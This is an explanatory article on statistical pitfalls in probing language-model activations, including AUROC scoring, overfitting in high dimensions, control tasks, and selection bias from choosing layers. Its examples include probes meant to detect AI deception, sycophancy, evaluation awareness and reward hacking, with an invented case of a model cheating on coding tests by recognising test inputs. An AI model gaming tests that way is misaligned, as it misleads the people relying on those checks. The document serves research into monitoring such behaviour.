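# Overfitting and pre-registration in interpretability analyses of model activations

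## What is a direction in activations, and how is it scored?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. One of its common tools for large language models is a *direction*, a vector in the space of the model's internal numbers, chosen so that cases of one kind lie further along it than cases of another. The two kinds are usually behavioural states, which are labels for what the model did or was about to do. For example, the model might have given in to a user's mistaken claim in one set of conversations and held firm in the other.

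Such directions are useful for monitoring because the model already computes its internal numbers while answering, so checking them takes little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that Google DeepMind trained on the internals of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of them performed about as well as a language model prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the classifiers that the company put into user-facing versions of Gemini. However, classifiers trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Researchers also use directions for steering, where they add the vector to the model's internals during computation to push a behaviour up or down. A third use is auditing, where they look for something that the model's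 answers may not reveal. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to build a direction that separates test-like requests from requests that look like ordinary use.

### From text to a point

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position it holds a list of numbers, and it updates the list layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the list that is already there:

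list after layer ℓ = list after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + perceptron output

Every layer reads from and adds to this running sum, called the *residual stream*. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is an *activation*.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers. A 50-token prompt yields 4,000 activations, one per token at each layer. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, the 8,192 numbers specify a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Averages, distances and angles in that space follow the same formulas as on paper, even though nobody can picture it.

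To represent a whole transcript as a single point, a researcher picks a layer, then either picks one token position or pools several. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used the last position before the reply to study why Llama answers some mildly awkward requests but responds to others with a clarifying question. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the last token, a plain average over tokens and a learned weighting, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour. Pooling over every token worked best for identifying high-stakes conversations, because the evidence is spread across the whole text, while agreement with a false claim showed up mainly in the last word or so of the reply.

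Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream makes individual coordinates special, so a concept may lie along any linear combination of them. Researchers therefore look for a direction rather than a single coordinate. The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts lie along straight lines. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

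### Fitting a direction

The simplest recipe is the *difference in means*. Average the activations of the positive group, average those of the negative group, and subtract:

w = mean of positives − mean of negatives

The result w points from the centre of one cloud of points to the centre of the other. A case's score is the dot product w · h, found by multiplying its activation h by w coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The score measures how far along the direction the case lies. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, uses this method but first rescales w to length 1. Rescaling makes the dot product a projection in the strict geometric sense. It also divides every score by the same number, so the order of the cases does not change.

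Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The positive cases are (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and the negative cases are (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). The direction is the difference between the means, (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). The positive cases score 3×3 − 1×1 = 8 and 3×5 − 1×3 = 12, and the negative cases score 1 and −1. A new case at (2, 2) scores 4, between the two groups. With 8,192 coordinates, the calculation is the same but the sums have more terms.

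A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on activations, most often by logistic regression. It converts a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities agree with the known labels as closely as possible, usually under a penalty that discourages large weights. The finished weights form a vector too, so a probe also defines a direction, and w · h again gives one score per case.

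The two methods can give different directions. The difference in means depends only on the two groups' averages, while logistic regression responds to individual cases, especially those near the boundary. Logistic regression can also give weight to a coordinate where the groups differ only slightly, if the spread within each group is even smaller. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on a smaller Llama model, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high stakes on unfamiliar data, and the difference in means was better at detecting sycophancy, the habit of deferring to a user's false belief.

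The difference in means is relatively stable when there are few cases. Jalal-Kamali split 100 prompts into halves, fitted a direction on each half, and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.82 for difference in means but only 0.29 for a penalised regression, though the regression directions ranked unseen prompts about as well. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore sort prompts about equally well, which is a reason to be cautious about calling a fitted vector *the* direction for a behaviour.

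### Scoring a direction with AUROC

Once every case has a score, the researcher measures how well the scores separate the groups, usually with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random case from the positive group scores above a random case from the negative group, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*.

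The AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher, with each tie counted as half. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes nine pairs. The positive case at 0.9 scores higher than all three negatives, and the other two positives each score higher than two negatives. That gives 7 pairs of 9, or an AUROC of 0.78. A perfect ranking would give 1.0, and scores unrelated to the labels would give about 0.5. In a real example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans on a five-point scale. With ties counted as half, the abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of the 2,958 pairs, an AUROC of 0.893.

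AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if the top case had scored 900 instead of 0.9, the AUROC would still be 0.78. AUROC also doesn't require a cutoff, whereas accuracy does. In the example above, a cutoff of 0.5 classifies four of the six cases correctly and a cutoff of 0.35 classifies five. Bajwa and Poesio preferred AUROC because the raw scores of a logistic probe centre on zero and those of a difference-in-means direction do not, so no single cutoff would be fair to both. A working monitor still needs a cutoff, and a high AUROC does not determine what it should be.

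The score also depends on which pairs are counted. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of whether activations carry a sign that a model's attempt at a problem will pass or fail, compares passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem, so separating easy problems from hard ones does not raise a direction's score.

AUROC also depends on the sign of the scores. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses their order, so an AUROC of 0.78 becomes 0.22. The analyst must therefore say beforehand which group should score higher. Someone who chooses the sign after looking at the data can report every 0.22 as a 0.78 and will never see a result below 0.5. The widely used R package pROC chooses the sign from the data by default, and its *Frequently asked questions* warn that randomised data will then score above 0.5 on average. When the direction is a difference in means, the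 order of subtraction sets the sign during fitting. The analyst must keep that sign on new data, where an AUROC of 0.22 means that the prediction failed.

### One direction, two scores

In an invented example, a researcher has 100 transcripts of a model working on a coding test. The model cheated in 50 of them, for instance with code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, and did not cheat in the other 50. The researcher records one activation per transcript, each with thousands of coordinates, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. Its AUROC on those transcripts is 1.00, meaning that the cheating transcript scores higher in all 2,500 pairs of one cheating and one non-cheating transcript. Before looking at any further results, the researcher commits to testing the same direction, with the same sign, on 50 new transcripts with cheating and 50 without,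 all from coding tasks absent from the first set. The AUROC on the new transcripts is 0.52, meaning that the cheating transcript scores higher in 1,300 of the 2,500 pairs. By Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error, a direction unrelated to cheating would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of comparisons of this size, so 0.52 is consistent with guessing.

The numbers are made up, but people do look for such directions. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a difference-in-means direction that accompanies this kind of cheating in open-weight models. The direction was fitted on simple synthetic code examples.

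An AUROC means little unless we know which cases it was computed on. The 1.00 is an *in-sample* score, computed on the same cases that produced the direction. A *held-out* score comes from cases that weren't used to fit or choose the direction. A *transfer* score comes from a different kind of data, such as another task or style of conversation. The gap between held-out and transfer scores can be large. Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on short factual statements that the model had supposedly produced under instructions to be honest or to deceive. On held-out statements of the same sort, three of the probes scored 1.000. On two other deception datasets, pooled, the best probe scored 0.722.

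Analyses also differ in when the researcher settles on the comparison. In an *exploratory* analysis, the researcher is still deciding what to compare by trying out groupings, reading transcripts, fitting directions and keeping what looks promising. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the researcher fixes the groups, direction, sign and measure before the results come in, so the results can contradict the hypothesis. This kind of comparison is called a *pre-specified contrast*. Researchers can pre-register it by filing a dated record of the plan, which lets others check the order of events.

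Jalal-Kamali's study includes both exploratory and confirmatory work, in a part that concerns the behaviour of six models rather than their activations. In the exploratory step, responses to a first batch of 20 prompts in each category suggested that two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, resist instructions to keep ethical considerations out of their reasoning. That pattern alone could have been a quirk of those prompts. Before collecting the main data, Jalal-Kamali committed to one comparison, between those two models and the other four. On the 80 prompts that were not used to form the hypothesis, the two models resisted in 33 of 160 responses and the other four in 1 of 320.

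In the invented case, the exploratory result did not replicate on the new pairs, and the two scores are hard to reconcile at first. A direction that captured how cheating appears in the model's activations should also have ordered most of the new pairs correctly. But if the direction captured nothing of the kind, it seems strange that it ordered all of the first 2,500 pairs correctly.

A perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence of a real signal when coordinates far outnumber cases. Jalal-Kamali's probe for clarifying questions had 8,192 inputs and 100 labelled prompts, 42 of one kind and 58 of the other. The paper states that such a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not any real signal exists. In this case there was a real signal, since the probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.87 on prompts left out of the fitting,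 where chance is 0.5.

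## Why can a direction fitted afterwards separate almost any two groups?

A probe with 8,192 inputs has far more weights to adjust than 100 prompts can constrain. Suppose a researcher wants a direction w and an offset b that give every positive case a score of exactly +1 and every negative case a score of exactly −1. Each case adds one equation,

w · h + b = +1 (positive case) or −1 (negative case),

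and the unknowns are the d coordinates of w plus the offset. When there are at most d + 1 cases, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. The labels may record which prompts drew a clarifying question, or they may come from tossing a coin 100 times.

The argument requires the points to be in general position, meaning that they avoid exact coincidences such as three points on one line. Activations with thousands of coordinates nearly always meet this condition, but they fail it when a researcher samples several replies to one prompt and records the activation just before each reply. Those activations are identical, so no direction can separate the replies that gave in from those that held firm.

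### Cover's theorem and data piling

Three points from the earlier two-coordinate example can be separated by some direction however they are split into two groups. The positive cases are (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the negative case is (1, 2). The direction (1, −1) gives both positives a score of 2 and the negative a score of −1. If the labels are changed so that (5, 3) is alone in its group, the direction (1, 2) gives it a score of 11 and the other two points a score of 5. If (3, 1) is alone instead, the direction (1, −4) gives it a score of −1 and the other two a score of −7.

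A fourth point breaks the guarantee. If four points sit at the corners of a square and the labels alternate around it, no straight line separates the two pairs. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, studied linear boundaries of this kind, and the counting theorem that carries Cover's name followed in 1965. It gives the number of labellings that a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can separate. For N points in d dimensions, with an offset allowed, the number is

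2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. Four points in the plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two missing ones are the alternating squares.

Orhan (2014) proves the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the old points according to their labels can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of old labellings that produce two new ones equals the count for the old points in one dimension fewer. Repeating this step gives the sum.

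The fraction of labellings that a hyperplane can separate rises quickly around the point where the number of adjustable weights is half the number of cases. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 cases as one group or the other. A hyperplane can separate roughly 4% of these labellings with 40 coordinates, exactly half with 49, about 99% with 60, and all of them with 99 or more. Residual streams with thousands of coordinates have far more than enough to separate any labelling of a few hundred transcripts.

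In that regime, a direction can separate the groups and also collapse each one onto a single value, because the equations at the start of this section give every positive case one score and every negative case another. Statisticians call this *data piling*. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, credit Ahn and Marron (2010) with showing that such directions exist whenever d is at least N − 1. There are usually many, and the one that leaves the widest gap between the two piles is called the *maximal data piling direction*. A histogram of scores along it would show two spikes with nothing between them, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

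Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, recorded activations from Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour. Each set supplied 500 activations for answers that matched a behaviour and 500 for answers that did not, in 4,096 dimensions. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped heavily along the difference in means. Linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for the spread within each group, separated the same activations completely, and logistic regression left minimal overlap. But 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions can be completely separated under any labelling, so the separation is not by itself evidence about how the model represents the behaviour.

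A direction that fits its own data perfectly can also work on new cases. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) builds on a result about datasets whose dimension grows while the number of cases stays fixed. Under suitable conditions, there are directions along which independent test cases pile up too, and some of these directions classify new cases almost perfectly. Jalal-Kamali's probe for clarifying questions is a practical example. The in-sample score is the same whether or not a direction works on new cases, so it can't be used to tell which directions do.

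### How a difference in means fits noise

The difference in means is less flexible than a probe because it uses the labels only to compute two averages. It still overfits, and we can calculate by how much when the data are pure noise.

Suppose each group has n cases, and each case has d coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution is the same for both groups, so any difference between them is due to chance.

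1. In any one coordinate, each group's average has variance 1/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2/n. With n = 50 the averages typically differ by about 0.2, purely by chance.
2. The direction w collects these chance differences. Its squared length is the sum of d squared differences, or about 2d/n.
3. The gap between the groups' average scores is w · (mean of positives − mean of negatives). The bracket is w itself, so the gap is w · w, the squared length.
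4. Within a group, the scores have a standard deviation of about the length of w. Dividing the gap by this spread leaves the length of w, so the groups lie about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart.

To turn a separation into an AUROC, take one random positive score and one random negative score. Their difference has a mean equal to the separation and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that it is above zero is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For the noise example this gives

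in-sample AUROC ≈ Φ(√(d/n)).

With 50 cases per group, the in-sample AUROC is about 0.67 for 10 coordinates, 0.84 for 50 and 1.00 for 4,096. The held-out AUROC is 0.5 for all three sizes, because the new cases did not influence w and their scores do not differ systematically between groups. These figures are for one direction at one layer, and keeping the best of many layers would raise the in-sample AUROC further.

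The groups appear to separate because each case is scored against a direction, w, that was computed partly from that case. Each positive case makes up 1/n of the positive average, so its dot product with w includes its activation multiplied by itself and divided by n, which is about d/n. Each negative case makes up 1/n of the average that is subtracted, so it gets about −d/n. The difference, 2d/n, accounts for the whole gap. With 4,096 coordinates and 50 cases per group, the gap is about 164, while the scores within a group have a standard deviation of only about 13.

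An unpenalised probe needs fewer coordinates than the difference in means to reach a perfect fit. With 100 cases, it can do so from 99 coordinates upwards, where the difference in means averages about 0.92 on noise. The difference in means needs about 270 coordinates to reach 0.99, and the probe's advantage disappears long before 4,096 dimensions.

### A real difference mixed with noise

Now suppose that the groups do differ. Their true means lie δ standard deviations apart along one direction, and everything else is as before. The fitted w is the true difference plus the same chance differences, so its squared length is about δ² + 2d/n. On the cases used for fitting, the separation is again the length of w:

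in-sample separation ≈ √(δ² + 2d/n).

New cases differ only along the true direction, and w points only partly that way. The cosine of the angle between the two is δ/√(δ² + 2d/n), so

held-out separation ≈ δ²/√(δ² + 2d/n).

If δ = 2, d = 100 and n = 50, the squared length of w is 4 + 4 = 8, half from signal and half from noise, so w lies 45 degrees from the true direction. The separation is 2.83 in-sample (AUROC 0.98) and 1.41 on held-out data (AUROC 0.84). The true direction would give an AUROC of 0.92. The in-sample AUROC is therefore inflated even though the effect is real, and the drop on held-out data doesn't mean that there is no effect.

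The table keeps δ = 2, so that the ideal direction always scores 0.92, and varies the other two quantities.

| Dimensions | Cases per group | In-sample AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the third row, the held-out score barely shows a substantial real difference. In a test the size of the invented cheating study, 0.59 would be as consistent with guessing as the 0.52 was. So the 0.52 is evidence against the direction the researcher fitted, but the activations may still contain signs of cheating, because 100 transcripts may be too few to find the right direction.

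The table also shows that a lower in-sample score can go with a better direction. Adding cases lowers the in-sample AUROC and raises the held-out AUROC, and both approach 0.92. In this model the product of the two separations is always δ², so the true separation, δ, is their geometric mean.

### Effective dimension

The formulas assume that every coordinate varies equally and independently. Real activations don't behave like this, since they vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variance. Repeating the noise calculation with unequal variances gives the same result, except that d becomes an *effective dimension*:

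d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ).

The effective dimension is d if all d variances are equal, and close to 1 if one variance is vastly larger than the rest combined. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 400 and the other 4,086 have a variance of 1. The effective dimension is then about 41. With 50 cases per group, the difference in means separates two groups of pure noise with an in-sample AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 1.00 if all the variances were equal.

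An unpenalised probe doesn't have this protection, because it can put very large weights on directions where activations hardly vary. Stretching or shrinking a coordinate doesn't affect whether a hyperplane can separate the points, so all 4,096 dimensions still count for such a probe. This would explain why Braun's two groups could overlap along the difference in means while linear discriminant analysis separated them completely.

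Effective dimension depends on the model and the layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used a related measure, the share of principal components needed to explain a set fraction of the variance, with thresholds from 50% to 95%. This share declined gradually through the layers in the Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia it collapsed in the middle layers, where very few components explained 95% of the variance, before rising again near the end. The collapse coincided with very large values in a few coordinates. The largest values reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model.

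Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting so that a few huge coordinates don't dominate. Rescaling can also raise the effective dimension, which lets a difference in means fit more noise. The same 100 transcripts might therefore give quite different in-sample scores before and after rescaling.

### Penalties, fewer dimensions and more data

Regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights, makes data piling harder. Carmichael and Marron studied this effect in the support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin between groups. When the penalty is weak and there are more dimensions than cases, the classifier's direction resembles a trimmed version of the maximal data piling direction. It becomes exactly the difference in means if the penalty is strong enough and the groups are the same size.

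Ridge regression, the linear probe that Li and Subramani used, has the same limit. Its weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the activations, y holds the labels and λ is now the strength of the penalty. As λ grows, the inverse matrix approaches a multiple of the identity and w approaches a multiple of Xᵀy. When the labels are +1 and −1 and the groups are equal in size, Xᵀy is the difference in means multiplied by n.

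So a stronger penalty can lower a probe's in-sample score only to that of the difference in means. On pure noise with 4,096 equal dimensions and 50 cases per group, that score is still 1.00. The penalty may produce a direction that works better on new cases, but it doesn't make the in-sample score believable.

Carmichael and Marron also found that when the groups differ in size, a strong penalty can push the offset so far that the classifier assigns every case to the larger group, even though its direction is still good. This matters for choosing a measure, because accuracy then looks very poor, while AUROC is unaffected because it ignores the offset.

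Dimension reduction lowers d. A researcher might keep only the first 100 principal components, computed without using the labels, and fit the direction there. In the idealised case with δ = 2 and 50 cases per group, going from 4,096 equal dimensions to 100 raises the held-out AUROC from 0.59 to 0.84 if the real difference lies within the 100. If it lies in the discarded part, the AUROC falls to 0.5. This is a risk because a behaviour may account for little of the overall variance. Li and Subramani found that probes stayed accurate even in layers where a handful of components explained nearly all the variance.

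More cases help without that risk, and a direction's stability helps show how many are enough. Braun fitted difference-in-means directions on random subsets of each dataset and compared them with the direction from all 500 pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the similarity somewhat. With pure noise, though, the direction from 100 pairs would have a cosine similarity of only about √(100/500) = 0.45 with the direction from all 500, so most of these directions reflect a consistent difference between the groups.

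Comparing directions fitted on two separate halves of the data avoids the overlap. If each half gives the true difference plus independent noise, the cosine similarity between the two directions is about δ²/(δ² + 2d/n), which is the share of each direction's squared length that is signal. Jalal-Kamali's two halves gave difference-in-means directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Under this assumption, about 18% of each direction's squared length was noise, a modest amount that is consistent with the probe's good performance on new prompts.

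### Shuffled labels as a baseline

With real activations, a researcher can measure the capacity to overfit directly by replacing the labels with random ones and fitting again. In the invented cheating study, an unpenalised probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels would again reach an in-sample AUROC of 1.00. If random labels do as well as the real ones, the real score has no value as evidence. (Shuffling can also show how far a held-out score would stray from 0.5 by chance, which is a separate use.)

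Hewitt and Liang (2019) turned this idea into a standard method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

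A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone. These scores came from sentences outside the training set, but most of the words in them had appeared in training, so a probe that could recognise a word could give the tag it had memorised. Testing on new sentences therefore gave little protection against this kind of memorisation.

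Hewitt and Liang then tried six ways of restraining the probes. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Penalising large weights could also help if the penalty was the right strength. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a grammatical rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags, but it reduced accuracy on a second task about sentence structure.

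Control tasks drew objections within a year. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most common tag for any word it hasn't seen. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language, but in a control task it must always have the same tag. The control therefore differs from the real task in more than being meaningless, and a gap between the two scores may partly reflect those other differences. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help. This measure favours probes that find a regularity easily, and it does not require the same tuning of the probe. Control tasks are still used, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a way to distinguish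 decodable information from a probe's own capacity.

Li and Subramani used the control when probing 25 language models in six languages for a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In the early layers, linear probes identified the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in English, but selectivity was close to zero. For inflection, accuracy was above 0.9 in most settings and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. The high accuracy for dictionary forms is therefore weak evidence that the models group related words together. They caution that part of the contrast may arise because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from.

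Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used probes and control tasks to study a question closer to behavioural states. They took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted from the activation whether the model would answer correctly in that run. On questions not used to fit the probe, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for a Llama model and 0.80 for a Qwen model. They concluded that a linear probe could decode the outcome in every task for the Llama model and in all but one for the Qwen model, whose weakest probe scored 0.52 on causal judgement questions.

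*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the most direct count of memorisation. It studies function vectors, which are difference-in-means directions taken from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Adding one to the activations can make a model perform the task without demonstrations. To test whether the activations contained the correct answer, Nadaf trained 1,272 small neural-network probes across 12 tasks and six models, and measured how often the right token was among a probe's ten highest-scoring guesses. Of the 591 probes that achieved this for at least 95% of their training cases, 165 did so for at least half of the cases with unseen inputs, and the other 426 (72%) did so for fewer than 10%. These probes often fit real activations closely without generalising, but the 72% is not an estimate for linear directions, because the probes have a hidden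 layer of 1,024 units and choose among the model's entire vocabulary.

The control also revealed an error that testing on unseen inputs had missed. On the task of naming an object's colour, the probes put the right token in their top ten for 82% to 88% of unseen objects, in all six models. Probes trained on shuffled colours managed 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could ignore the object and list the common ones every time. Nadaf had required a selectivity of at least 0.05 before counting an answer as decodable, and all six results failed. This shortcut doesn't work with AUROC, because a probe that gives every case the same score ties all the pairs and gets 0.5.

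## How does choosing a layer, token or comparison inflate the score?

Scoring a direction on held-out cases guards against overfitted weights, but only if those cases don't influence which direction the researcher reports. Suppose a researcher fits one direction at each of a model's 60 layers using only the training transcripts, then scores all 60 on the held-out transcripts and reports the highest AUROC, which comes from layer 41. The held-out transcripts didn't affect the weights, but the researcher used them to choose the layer. They have therefore become part of the fitting data, and some of the reported score is due to chance.

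### How many analyses one dataset allows

A study of activations involves at least eight decisions, most with several defensible options. Here are those decisions for a hypothetical study of whether a model gives in to a user's false claim.

| Decision | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any of 60 |
| Position | The user's last message, the opening of the reply, or the end of the reply |
| Pooling | The last token of that stretch, or the average over it |
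| Estimator | Difference in means, or logistic regression |
| Label definition | A partial concession counts as giving in, or it doesn't |
| Exclusions | Keep very short replies, or drop them |
| Groups | Compare giving in with holding firm, or with ordinary conversation |
| Sign | Either group could score higher |

The first four rows allow 60 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 720 analyses. The next three rows bring the total to 5,760, and leaving the sign open doubles it. Searching individual attention heads instead of whole layers can add thousands of candidates.

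Researchers decide how to define a label, though the definition can look like a fact about the data. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied reasoning models that sometimes write that they may be in a test. A second model judged each transcript, and the researchers counted only clear suspicions of a test, not suspicions that the scenario was fictional. Another team could reasonably count both and would get different groups from the same transcripts.

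### The best of 60 layers

Suppose that the activations carry no information about the behaviour and that the held-out set has 25 cases per group. The AUROC at any one layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)] = √(51 / 7,500) ≈ 0.08,

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A researcher who fixed the layer beforehand would get a score between 0.34 and 0.66 about 95% of the time.

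The highest of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. If the 60 layers gave independent scores, the best would average about 0.5 + 2.32 × 0.082 = 0.69. Any score above about 0.64 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and at least one of the 60 layers would pass that test 95% of the time. On a fresh set of transcripts, that best-scoring layer would average 0.5.

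The next table gives the average best score for other numbers of analyses and cases when there is no signal, using the same normal approximation.

| Independent analyses | 25 cases per group | 60 per group | 250 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 720 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The number of cases affects the best score more than the number of analyses does. Going from 60 analyses to 720 raises the best score in the first column by 0.07, while using ten times as many cases lowers the best score from 60 analyses by 0.13. If the researcher also picks the sign at each layer afterwards, the best score from 60 analyses with 25 cases per group rises from 0.69 to about 0.71.

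In a real model, scores at different layers are correlated, which lowers all these figures. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so directions fitted at neighbouring layers tend to rank the held-out cases similarly, and chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If the scores at every pair of layers had correlation ρ, the excess over 0.5 would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of 60 would average 0.59. In practice, the correlation is high between neighbours and lower between distant layers, so no single ρ describes a model. A researcher can measure the effect by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search, including the choice of the best layer, which is the idea behind the max-statistic correction.

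### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem long before anyone probed language models. Functional MRI records activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, typically around 100,000 of them. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to a task and then analyse only those. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for using the same data in both steps. Double dipping distorts the results unless the final statistic is independent of the selection rule when there is no effect.

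Their main demonstration included a held-out set. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They divided the scans only after this selection, training a linear classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

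They then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. The selection had kept the voxels that by chance behaved consistently in the odd and even runs, so the two halves were no longer independent. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75%. The flawed analysis had given similar scores to a real effect and to one that the corrected analysis could not detect.

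They also showed that selecting data by one comparison can bias another. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested A against B in the same data. The difference between A and B was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected by chance. A researcher would risk the same bias by choosing the layer where giving in differs most from ordinary conversation, then using the same giving-in transcripts to compare giving in with holding firm at that layer.

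Of 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the distorted result and many distortions could be small.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, estimated that because brain scans and personality questionnaires are noisy, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.74. Many papers reported higher correlations. The team asked the researchers behind 55 papers about their methods, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

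To show how selection inflates a score, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. They kept the instruments with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87. With so many instruments and so few days, some were bound to match the weather by chance, so the figure is no basis for predicting prices.

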